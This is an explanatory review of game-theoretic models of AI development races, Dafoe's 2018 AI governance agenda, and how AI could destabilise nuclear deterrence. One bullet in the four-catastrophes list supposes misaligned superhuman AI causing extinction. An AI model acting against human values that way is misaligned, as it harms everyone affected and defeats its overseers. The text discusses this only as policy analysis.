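The effect of adding competitors depends on whose carelessness can cause a catastrophe. In the 2013 model, a team suffers from its own lack of precautions only if it wins. With n evenly matched teams, each wins one time in n, so a team's recklessness adds less to its own risk as others join. In the 2025 model, every player's technology goes into use and the most reckless player sets the risk for all. A player that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's bears the added danger whether it wins or loses, while its potential gain shrinks as more players join, because a slight improvement is less likely to beat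 nine rivals than one. If only the winner's technology could cause the catastrophe, more players would again mean less restraint.

The figures in the table assume that the players settle on the safest equilibrium. Everyone being completely reckless is always an equilibrium too, since one player's caution achieves nothing if the others take none. If the contest is decisive enough, it is the only equilibrium, however little the players care about winning.

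A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached a conclusion closer to the 2013 one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). They study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises existential risk.

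Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each would expect to be worse off if it achieved AGI. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources can make the race safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many.

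A regulator deciding whether to break up or merge AI companies would therefore need to know whether the main danger comes from the first company to succeed or from the most careless one.

### When rivals can respond to each other

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety levels once, but real companies can slow down, see what their rivals do, and speed up again. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

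In one later model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. If disasters arrive at a constant rate below 0.5 whenever capability is ahead, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and holding back are equilibria, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 1, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. When the danger is moderate, therefore, firms may still race even though both would prefer to hold back.

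Stronger rivalry can reduce the danger in this model, which enmity never does in the 2013 model. If the rival's progress lowers a firm's profits at a rate of 1.5 instead of 1, the firms can sustain a safe pace once the disaster rate reaches 0.25. Racing together is then less profitable for both, so they have less to gain from abandoning restraint.

Openness also helps by making it harder to race in secret, a possibility that the 2013 model could not include. A firm that can hide its newest systems until release can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint holds only if the rival can react soon enough. But *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that transparency can backfire when stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that the other may never stop. With faster detection, each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival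 has stopped, and neither will stop if both are waiting.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can even cause delay, because firms may hold back a product to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing can serve both states if they consider losing control of the AI much worse than losing the race. Uncertainty about who would win makes a pause easier to sustain, much as lower decisiveness does. The model supports only the conditional claim about pausing, and provides little evidence of how governments actually weigh the two losses. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition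 on superintelligence.

### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved a player 1.5 steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice added to the risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

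Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment did not support the predictions they had registered in advance. Participants were about as reckless when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data from 338 participants. In one version of the analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, consistent with the models of laggards, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version and not significant in another. The finding in the paper's title still needs an experiment designed to test it.

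*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with advanced language models as players. The models' strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's, so the models are poor substitutes for human participants.

Neither experiment tests the safety-performance trade-off, because the rules of the game make unsafe moves faster. A test would have to measure how much time or performance AI developers lose when they take more precautions. Without that measurement, the models can show what follows from the trade-off but not how strong it is.

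### The language of racing

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised a different objection, that describing AI development as a race could do harm by making cooperation harder and encouraging the behaviour it describes. For this reason, Bova and colleagues mostly write "competition" instead of "race". Before publishing the 2018 forum post, its author asked people at relevant organisations whether it might feed a self-fulfilling prophecy. They were not worried about a simple, nuanced piece.

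Emery-Xu and colleagues point out one way the harm could come about: a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive. When a leader announces that whoever masters AI first will rule the world, rivals have reason to think that leader considers the race decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warned in 2023 that excitement about language models could raise the danger unnecessarily if it proved unfounded. Progress since then has made that excitement harder to dismiss as unfounded, but false beliefs about a rival's intentions would still be dangerous. Finding out how much the word "race" contributes to such beliefs would require evidence about officials and executives, which the models cannot provide.

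### Which conclusions hold across the models

The best-supported conclusion is that races become more dangerous as small leads become more decisive. This holds across most of the range that Emery-Xu and colleagues examined, and Polborn found the same in a model with a different kind of catastrophe. In most of the models, developers also take more risks when they have more to lose from a rival's victory. The main exception is Fudenberg and Koh's result, which depends on firms being able to see and respond to each other's moves.

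The 2013 results about information, close races and the number of teams are much less secure, because each can reverse under assumptions at least as plausible as the originals. Efforts to reduce hostility, or to make second place less bad, therefore have broader support than a general policy of secrecy or mergers. Even that support depends on safety trading off against performance, an assumption built into nearly all of these models.

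## The 2018 research agenda of the Centre for the Governance of AI

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe asked whether one of the main results of the 2013 race model was robust, years before most of the later models appeared. Only about five of the agenda's 53 pages cover races and ways of ending them. The rest cover topics from the price of computing power to the design of global institutions, and consist largely of questions that Dafoe hoped others would answer.

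### Purpose and readers

Dafoe wanted to introduce researchers to a field that had few members and no textbook. He wrote most of the text and thanked several dozen people for comments and related work. They included Bostrom and Shulman, who had co-written the 2013 report, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

Dafoe used most of the preface to warn readers about the agenda. He said that it was long and dense, that parts of it lay outside his expertise, and that it would not tell them what to work on first. He also said it was not comprehensive. GovAI called it the most comprehensive attempt to date in its annual report for the same year, which could also be true because the field was so young.

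The agenda focuses on extreme risks because Dafoe was writing for scholars, policymakers and donors who prioritize such risks. Many of them belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find ways to do the most good. Dafoe added that this focus did not necessarily mean extreme disasters were likely or mattered most. He wrote more about risks than benefits partly because risks often leave less time to prepare and markets are less likely to address them.

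To estimate when advanced AI might arrive, Dafoe relied on a survey of AI researchers that he had helped to run. The median respondent gave about a 10% chance that AI would surpass people at every task within a decade, and about a 25% chance within two decades. Dafoe warned that these forecasts were not especially reliable, since the respondents were experts in AI rather than in forecasting.

To show why the subject was urgent, Dafoe described a leading laboratory that sees a breakthrough coming and concludes that a big push over the next 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. Nobody knows which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. The laboratory must decide what to do, and governments must decide how to respond to it. He defined the AI governance problem as preparing for this situation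 and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

Dafoe's subject was "transformative AI", meaning AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. Other writers used the phrase for anything from the reorganisation of one industry to a change as large as the industrial revolution. Dafoe chose a meaning in between, partly so that researchers would not overlook a transformation that started small. He pointed out that the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people.

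### Three clusters of research

Dafoe compared the field to planning a new city. That work includes knowing the price and strength of steel, dealing with developers and residents who want different things, and drawing up a plan for the best city they could build together. He called the corresponding parts of AI governance the technical landscape, AI politics and AI ideal governance.

Researchers on the *technical landscape* ask what AI will be able to do, when, and how much safety will be lost in the process. One of their first questions is whether progress will be sudden, as it could be, for example, if a better algorithm arrives when there is already plenty of computing power to run it. If most important abilities arrive together, there is little point in studying the order in which they appear. Dafoe also wrote that a good forecasting question should have an unambiguous answer and be hard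 to game. The event should also have a reasonable chance of happening soon, because forecasters learn little from a list of events that almost certainly won't happen for decades.

*AI politics* covers domestic politics, the world economy and international security. Its topics include races, surveillance, inequality, the market power of a few large companies, and the effects of AI on nuclear deterrence.

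*AI ideal governance* is about what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe admitted that this was the least developed part of the agenda, but he argued for starting early because rivals might cooperate more easily if they could see an attractive result. They might also accept some commitments now that they would refuse later. For instance, a promise to share future wealth is easier to make before anyone knows who will have it.

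### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe listed four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Robust totalitarianism: lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and pervasive sensors could shift power from the public to elites and leaders, and leave democracies vulnerable to takeover.
- War between great powers, possibly nuclear: a sudden shift in power or the prospect of a successful first strike could tempt a state into a preventive war, and a crisis could escalate faster than people can manage.
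- Misaligned superhuman AI: systems that do not fully share human values could cause extinction or some other permanent loss. Dafoe thought this much more likely if laboratories and countries race.
- Value erosion from competition: even if people escape the other dangers, each actor may repeatedly have to choose between what it finally values and what it must do to keep its power and wealth.

Of the risks in the agenda, only misaligned AI requires a system to behave in a way its makers did not intend. Dafoe also described "AI systemic risks", which emerge from many agents competing and cooperating, and called this perspective relatively neglected. Six months later, he and Zwetsloot introduced the term "structural risk" for much the same idea.

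Dafoe treated all four catastrophes as negative externalities, because most of the harm would fall on people who had not caused it. Governments usually deal with such harms through taxes, liability or regulation. Those remedies are harder to apply here because the harms may be enormous and difficult to predict. The harms also cross borders, with no government having authority over both the United States and China, and affect future generations, who cannot sue before they are born.

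He therefore put great weight on institutions, including norms and political agreements. He thought building the right ones was plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the dangers, and that avoiding disaster without them might take a "technical miracle".

The claim that institutions are necessary is easier to accept than the claim that they are nearly sufficient. Institutions can give developers time and reasons to be careful, but they cannot ensure that anyone knows how to build a safe superhuman AI. If nobody does, institutions would have to stop its development, which goes far beyond the usual remedies for an externality. Value erosion also fits the label "externality" awkwardly, because the competitors give up things they value themselves and so have a collective action problem even if no bystander suffers.

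### What makes a race dangerous

Dafoe calls a contest a technology race when being ahead of the others brings large gains. In such a race, a good product that comes second may be worth very little.

A made-up example shows why this lowers caution. Two equally able firms can each test a product or skip the tests. A firm that skips them runs a 20% risk that its product fails and earns nothing, but it always beats a firm that tests. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first.

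If a working product earns 10 whether it comes first or second, skipping the tests lowers a firm's expected earnings from 10 to 8, so both firms test. Now suppose that a working product earns 18 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second. If both firms test, each can still expect 10. But a firm that skips the tests while its rival runs them can expect 14.4 (80% of 18), and a firm that tests while its rival skips gets only 2. So both firms skip, and each can expect 8. The technology, the risk and the total prize of 20 are the same in both cases, and only the split between first and second place has changed.

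Dafoe suspected that great caution before deployment might be close to both necessary and sufficient for making powerful AI safe. If so, a race would undermine the caution that safety most depends on. He also expected racers to give up other values, including transparency, accountability and democracy. His definition of a race combines enmity and decisiveness, which the later models separate.

Dafoe was less sure about the effect of a narrow lead. He called it "plausible and important" that races are more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead, as in the 2013 model with public capabilities, but asked whether this conclusion was robust. In a footnote, he cited a 2004 model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which a race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. He was right to leave the question open, since he later found with Stafford and Trager that a wide gap can be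 more dangerous than a tie if the laggard is desperate.

Dafoe also wondered what might set off a race. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, US intelligence already knew about Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to convince Americans that the satellite was not very important. But within months, public alarm had changed American technology policy and led to a new military research agency, ARPA. If this is a fair guide, a race may start even if officials understand the technology and do not want one. In 2018 Dafoe thought AlphaGo's victories were the closest thing so far to a Sputnik moment for AI, though mostly in countries such as China, Japan and South Korea, where people hold Go in high regard.

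### When a state might close or take over AI research

When Dafoe was writing, researchers published most basic AI work openly, and private companies mainly kept applications of known techniques to themselves. He thought this could change if AI came to look catastrophically dangerous or strategically important, either militarily or economically. A government might then *securitise* AI, which means treating it as a matter of national security. It could restrict what researchers publish, limit access to computing power or take charge of development.

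Dafoe asked how likely this was to happen before AI became transformative, what legal tools governments had, how companies and scientists would react, and what could be learned from earlier attempts to control a technology. He did not predict when it would happen.

Dafoe did offer one conditional argument for closing AI off. If a race is likely and close races are more dangerous, the leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. But this argument depends on the claim that close races are more dangerous, which he wanted others to test. Secrecy might also help to start a race, because a government that closes its laboratories gives its rivals a reason to believe in AI's military or economic potential. Dafoe warned in his introduction that this belief alone could put governments in charge and lead to a massively funded contest.

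The United States has since restricted access to computing power, one of the assets Dafoe had in mind. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The new limits also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Chip controls may well increase both the leader's advantage and enmity. These have opposite effects on safety in the 2013 model, so we cannot use it to determine whether the controls make a race safer.

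### From a worry to questions researchers can study

In January 2017, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said he wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety, and that he expected this to be especially hard among national governments. Dafoe used the remark in his slides for *Governing the AI Revolution*. Few people would disagree with it, but it is too broad for a researcher to do much with, so the agenda breaks it into smaller questions.

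One factor is how much safety costs. Dafoe described a range of views, from 1–10% of the cost of developing a system to more than 100%. Ordinary measures may be enough if the cost is modest and slightly better performance brings little reward, but the world may need much stronger institutions if safety is expensive and small improvements are well rewarded. Timing also matters, because a team that can do its safety work only after finishing everything else needs a lead at least as long as the safety work takes.

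This makes the size of the lead important. Researchers can include it in a model, as Armstrong and colleagues did, or try to measure it. To measure it, Dafoe suggested tracking the computing power, talent, data and money of each company and country, and asking how confident a leader can be about its rivals' performance.

Even if the research shows that the leader ought to slow down, the leader will hesitate unless its rivals slow down too. It therefore needs *verification*, a way to check whether they are keeping their word. Dafoe asked whether outsiders can tell if a system is safe, whether inspectors could examine a system's objectives without learning the secrets of its capabilities, and whether cryptography could allow close monitoring while protecting sensitive information.

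Inspections can't detect cheating immediately, so *breakout time* matters. In nuclear arms control, this is the time a state would need to make enough material for a bomb once it stopped respecting the limits. For AI, it could mean the time a cheater would need to gain a dangerous advantage. An agreement is fairly safe if breakout time is longer than the time needed to discover the cheating and respond.

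For example, suppose two countries agree to pause when one is 12 months ahead, but the other secretly continues at its old speed. If inspectors take three months to find out and the leader takes two more to restart its work, its lead shrinks to seven months. If it had started only four months ahead, it would now be a month behind. A narrow lead therefore requires faster inspection, whatever the lead's effect on how carefully the two sides work.

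Dafoe wanted a computer scientist, an economist and an arms-control specialist to each be able to work on part of this problem, and they could. But lead size and breakout time leave out some of the original worry. They measure only who is ahead and how quickly that could change, whereas Dafoe had listed transparency, accountability and democracy among the things that racers might give up.

### Six conditions for cooperation

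Dafoe thought it imperative to look for ways to avoid or end a race. States can rely on norms, non-binding agreements, treaties or permanent institutions, listed here from least to most formal. Norms can develop without anyone signing anything, but they tend to be crude. A treaty can state exactly what each party must do, although the parties have to cooperate more closely to reach one.

He then suggested six conditions that make international cooperation on transformative AI more likely, and judged how well AI met them:

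| Condition | Dafoe's judgement in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in an agreement | Possibly favourable, if they come to see unrestricted racing as an existential risk and cooperation as hugely beneficial |
| They otherwise trust each other | Fairly favourable, because relations between China and the West were better than in other arms races |
| They agree on what compliance means | Unfavourable |
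| Others can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Unfavourable, though new technical methods might help |
| A party loses little if the other side cheats | Unfavourable, though new technical methods might help |
| Neither side has much to gain from cheating | Unfavourable |

A party loses less from the other side's cheating if breakout takes a long time, if defence is easier than attack, or if the next generation of AI is unlikely to change much. Dafoe expected AI to compare badly with other technologies on these points.

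The favourable judgements concern how the parties see the danger and each other, while the unfavourable ones mostly concern the technology and its rewards. Attitudes can change quickly, for better or worse. Dafoe called the six conditions conjectures and did not weight them, so they do not yield a probability of cooperation.

### Four models of third-party control

States that do not trust one another can turn to an outside body. Dafoe described four versions, each more powerful than the one before:

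1. An international safety agency sets standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance.
2. A body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency also checks compliance and rules on violations. It can then authorise states to impose sanctions.
3. A stronger institution can enforce the rules itself.
4. An international body develops the technology and has a monopoly on its strategically important forms, outside the control of any great power.

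Dafoe considered the first almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. The fourth is modelled on the Atomic Development Authority, which American officials proposed in the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report and which would have owned the world's dangerous nuclear materials. The United States presented a version of this idea, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, but wanted international controls in place before it gave up its own bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. AI would raise the same difficulty, since a leading state would have to surrender its advantage to an untested body.

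A stronger institution would be better able to stop a race, but more dangerous in the wrong hands. Dafoe thought that preventing extreme risks might require centralised control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down. He recognised that a body with those powers could become totalitarian, the first catastrophe on his list, and asked how to design a government that would resist this. Elections, independent courts and the division of power have helped prevent it within countries, but nobody has tried them on a world monopoly over a military technology.

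He also asked whether a winning coalition could end the race, or whether one or more racers could "stabilise" the world on their own without risking catastrophe. Neither is much of an alternative to racing, because someone would probably have to win the race first.

### Hopes for cooperation in 2026

In 2018 Dafoe wrote that China and the West had "a relatively cooperative relationship" by the standards of other arms races. That is a low standard, since the obvious comparison is with the United States and the Soviet Union. The agenda also mentions the Trump trade war and Western fears that China was unfairly extracting technology from foreign firms.

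US-China relations have since been worse at times and better at others. Trump escalated the trade war in 2025 and China restricted its exports of rare earths, as Wu (2026) recounts in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. When Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they held hands and hugged briefly, but they had still not settled their disputes over AI chips and export controls, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Dafoe's description now fits how the two leaders treat each other better than it fits their AI policies.

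Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the US and Chinese governments held an official AI dialogue in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. The two leaders agreed to restart talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that on 17 November the talks were still due and no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Xiao's title suggests that governments that distrust each other may still cooperate on practical matters, which is a possible weakness in Dafoe's second condition. An incident channel is a good example because it is most useful when trust is low.

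The most substantial promise came out of the Shenzhen meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, AsiaOne reported. The promise resembles the norms that Dafoe says international cooperation often begins with, but it meets his other conditions less well. "Involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to approving a list too long to read, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which. Either country could also abandon the promise very quickly if removing the human takes only a software change.

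Even Dafoe's weakest institutional model, a safety agency, looks difficult for now because it needs governments that will accept common standards. On 19 November, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Some supporters of dialogue do not want formal commitments either. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices instead of an arms-control agreement. The discussions would cover cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, but not export controls. Such an exchange is more likely to survive political disputes, but it would address accidents and misuse without addressing the race.

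This falls far short of Dafoe's best hope, that both sides would come to see unrestricted racing as an existential risk. In May, according to Semafor, Bessent said the talks would focus on keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors", a danger the two governments can oppose together without slowing their own AI development. In November he still described America's technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

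## The 2019 essay on structural risk and its nuclear example

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe feared that AI could tempt a great power into a preventive war, but this was one of many dangers he listed. In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe made nuclear instability the leading example in their *Lawfare* essay on structural risk. By then, governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that the planners were considering too few problems and remedies.

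### Looking beyond the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the chain of causes behind a harm often extends well beyond the last step, which gives governments more places to intervene. A government that looks only at the last step will rely on better engineering, ethical guidelines, limits on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. They compared such harms to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

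Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, railways helped to cause it. European armies planned to move their troops on interlocking train timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. If it waited, it risked facing an enemy whose army was already in place. So even rulers who only wanted to defend themselves had a reason to mobilise early, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged.

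Changing one person's behaviour might have done little to reduce the danger, which is the test for a structural problem. A more patient general could not have rewritten several countries' timetables, and waiting alone would have endangered his own army. The test is less clear for heads of government. There were only a few of them, and an emperor who refused to mobilise might have prevented the war or lost it.

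### How AI and its surroundings affect each other

Cyber operations are one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of how AI can change people's incentives. A government can protect itself by breaking into a rival's networks early to see what the rival is planning, but the rival can't easily distinguish this from preparation for an attack. Scholars call this the *cybersecurity dilemma*. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, as many analysts feared in 2019, both governments have more reason to break in first and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

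The essay's clearest example of incentives affecting AI is a crash in early 2018 in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

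This is a good example of an accident that people's incentives helped cause, but it doesn't fit the test for a structural problem well. If the chief executive had guaranteed the unit's future, or a senior engineer had insisted on keeping the brake, the danger might have fallen a great deal.

Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change such incentives through regulation and liability. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the main obstacle was that regulators often lack money and expertise. No authority could impose such rules between countries. They quoted Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the United States would build fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. An official can therefore feel compelled to adopt a weapon despite understanding that it is prone to accidents.

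Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more social scientists and historians to study AI, since they are used to explaining how bad outcomes arise without anyone intending them. They also wanted governments to start work on shared norms and institutions. For these to succeed, countries would need to define the problem in roughly the same way, agree on what to allow, monitor compliance and punish violations. They cited two successes, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The United States left the missile treaty in 2002, so such success may be temporary.

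### The harms in the category

These are the harms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe used to explain structural risk:

| Harm | How it could arise |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Better tracking makes retaliatory forces seem insecure, so states escalate early in a crisis |
| Cyber conflict | Stronger attacks give states more reason to enter each other's networks first |
| Monopolistic markets | Larger companies get higher returns from AI and pull further ahead |
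| Job losses | Employers find it more attractive to replace workers with machines |
| Loss of privacy | Companies can collect, distribute and sell data more easily |
| Car crashes | Career and market pressures lead developers to accept more danger |
| Accidents with autonomous weapons | Armed forces accept unreliable systems because they fear being too slow |

Security scholars and economists already studied most of these, and none of them requires an AI system with goals of its own.

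A slide from 2019 gives a broader picture. Dafoe, in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, listed eight "structural sources of risk":

1. Diffuse harms and benefits
2. High uncertainty
3. A fast-moving, dynamic problem
4. Irreversible achievements
5. Unclear responsibility
6. Dual-use technology that is broadly available
7. A highly technical subject
8. Competitive incentives

The slides list the same eight items earlier, as "Governance Properties of AI", to explain why AI will be hard to govern. Competitive incentives can cause harm directly, as they did at Uber, whereas the technical difficulty of a subject mostly makes harm harder to prevent. If both count as structural sources of risk, so does almost anything that complicates regulation.

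### How better tracking could lead to nuclear war

A state has a secure *second-strike capability* if it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Accurate weapons have long threatened missiles in fixed silos, so the United States, Russia and China also put missiles on submarines or mobile launchers, which are harder to find. As long as each side believes these forces would survive an attack, neither has much reason to strike first.

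AI could weaken that trust in several steps:

1. A state uses AI to combine data from satellites, drones and other sensors, and finds its rival's submarines and mobile missiles more often.
2. The rival starts to doubt that enough of its weapons would survive an attack. The first state may have no intention of attacking, but it can't prove this.
3. In a crisis, the rival has a reason to act before it loses its weapons. It might put them on high alert, let field commanders decide when to launch, or strike first.
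4. The first state sees these preparations and has a reason to act sooner as well.

A made-up example shows where the pressure to strike first comes from. Suppose a state would lose 100 in a nuclear war whether it strikes first or second. Striking first is then worse than waiting unless an attack is certain. Now suppose each side can find some of the other's missiles, so a state that strikes first destroys part of the enemy's arsenal and loses only 80. If it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is 50%, its expected loss from waiting is 50, so it waits. If it thinks the chance is 85%, its expected loss from waiting is 85, so it strikes. Each side also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives both a reason to raise their estimates of the chance of attack.

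A war that began this way might involve no autonomous weapons. Every tracking system could have worked correctly, and every leader could have been trying to defend their country. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought it would still be correct to say that AI had raised the risk. They were more cautious about how likely the scenario was, and wrote that its plausibility "remains to be seen".

### What the RAND workshops found

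A year earlier, Geist and Lohn (2018) of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had examined the danger in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* The paper reported on three workshops in May and June 2017, attended by 16, 19 and 15 people. Nuclear-security specialists, AI researchers and officials, among others, discussed what might happen by 2040. The participants agreed that AI could seriously undermine nuclear stability, but disagreed about how.

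Geist and Lohn sorted their views into three camps. "Complacents" thought that the necessary tasks were too hard even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought that AI might make existing forces vulnerable, or at least appear so. "Subversionists" focused on how easily an enemy could trick an AI system. Trickery could make a crisis safer, since a state that can fool its rival's trackers may trust its missiles again. But a state that thinks it can fool its rival's early-warning system may be tempted to attack.

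The workshops are useful for identifying arguments, but they are weak evidence of how common each view was. Geist and Lohn noted that the AI researchers they invited were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so the complacent view may have been underrepresented.

A RAND model of attacks on mobile missile launchers gives more definite results. Even if an attacker knows where a launcher is, the launcher can move while the weapon is in flight. With a flight time of ten minutes, the attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher. If the attacker fired nuclear cruise missiles from nearby, one or two warheads could be enough. Even conventional weapons might work from a few minutes away, and the threat would then be more believable because leaders are more willing to use conventional weapons than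 nuclear ones.

The attacker therefore needs good software and must also move weapons close to the launchers, where they would greatly alarm the other side. Geist and Lohn saw an opportunity for arms control, because states could agree to keep such weapons at a distance and verify compliance.

Many workshop participants doubted that treaties could control AI itself, because AI and nuclear technology are so different. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), by contrast, calls nuclear policy a satisfactory template. The two views may be easier to reconcile than they look when the danger is to retaliatory forces. Inspectors would find it hard to count copies of a program, but they could monitor some of the sensors and missiles that an attacker would need.

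Geist and Lohn's most important point was that a tracking system can be dangerous even if it doesn't work, as long as a rival believes that it might. Missile defence had already shown that a state can provoke an arms race with technology that doesn't work. They thought a nearly effective system could be more dangerous than one that already works. The participants expected the riskiest period to come just after AI had made something new possible.

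AI could also reduce the danger. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. More reliable warning would make leaders less afraid of a surprise attack and more willing to wait. But if only one side had the better system, the other would probably feel more vulnerable.

### Why retaliatory forces are hard to threaten

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) set out the sceptics' case in more detail in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, drawing on past accidents, military plans and the technical literature. They had discussed a draft at a workshop in January 2018 but did not publish the paper until ten months after the *Lawfare* essay.

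To sink a missile submarine, an attacker has to detect it, confirm what it is, locate it precisely and keep track of it until a weapon arrives. This can take hours or days. Cheap underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, so the attacker would need enormous numbers of them to watch even part of an ocean. They also communicate slowly underwater and only over short distances. Relays on the surface would help, but the defender could jam them.

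The attacker could use fewer drones at chokepoints, the narrow passages between seas. But only Chinese and British submarines have to pass through chokepoints to reach their main targets, and China also has mobile missiles on land. To disarm a country, the attacker would have to find and destroy all its submarines at almost the same time.

Mobile missiles are hard to find for a similar reason. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had argued that satellites passing every 24 minutes, together with drones and other aircraft, could make these missiles much easier to find. Horowitz and colleagues replied that this assumes the sensors would still work during a war, when the enemy would be hiding its missiles and attacking the sensors.

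An attacker would also need an extremely high success rate. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 88%. If the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99%, the chance that at least one survives is still 18%. Few leaders would attack at those odds, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city.

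The software part of this case is the most outdated, because AI has improved enormously since 2019. The limits on batteries, sensors and underwater communication are more durable, but even these may not be permanent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a lead in AI could speed up progress in other technologies as well as in AI itself, and that the balance of power might then shift very quickly. As a remedy, it proposes building guarantees into AI hardware that would help a state show that its AI work will not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents.

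For now, those who doubt that AI makes a disarming strike possible have the stronger case. But Horowitz and colleagues agreed with Geist and Lohn that false beliefs about this could be dangerous. A government that wrongly thinks its missiles are vulnerable may put them on high alert.

### What insecure states might do

Horowitz and colleagues predicted that states with insecure nuclear forces would accept riskier kinds of automation. The Soviet Union reportedly built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to Geist and Lohn, Soviet officials rejected a fully automatic version and kept a human in the loop.

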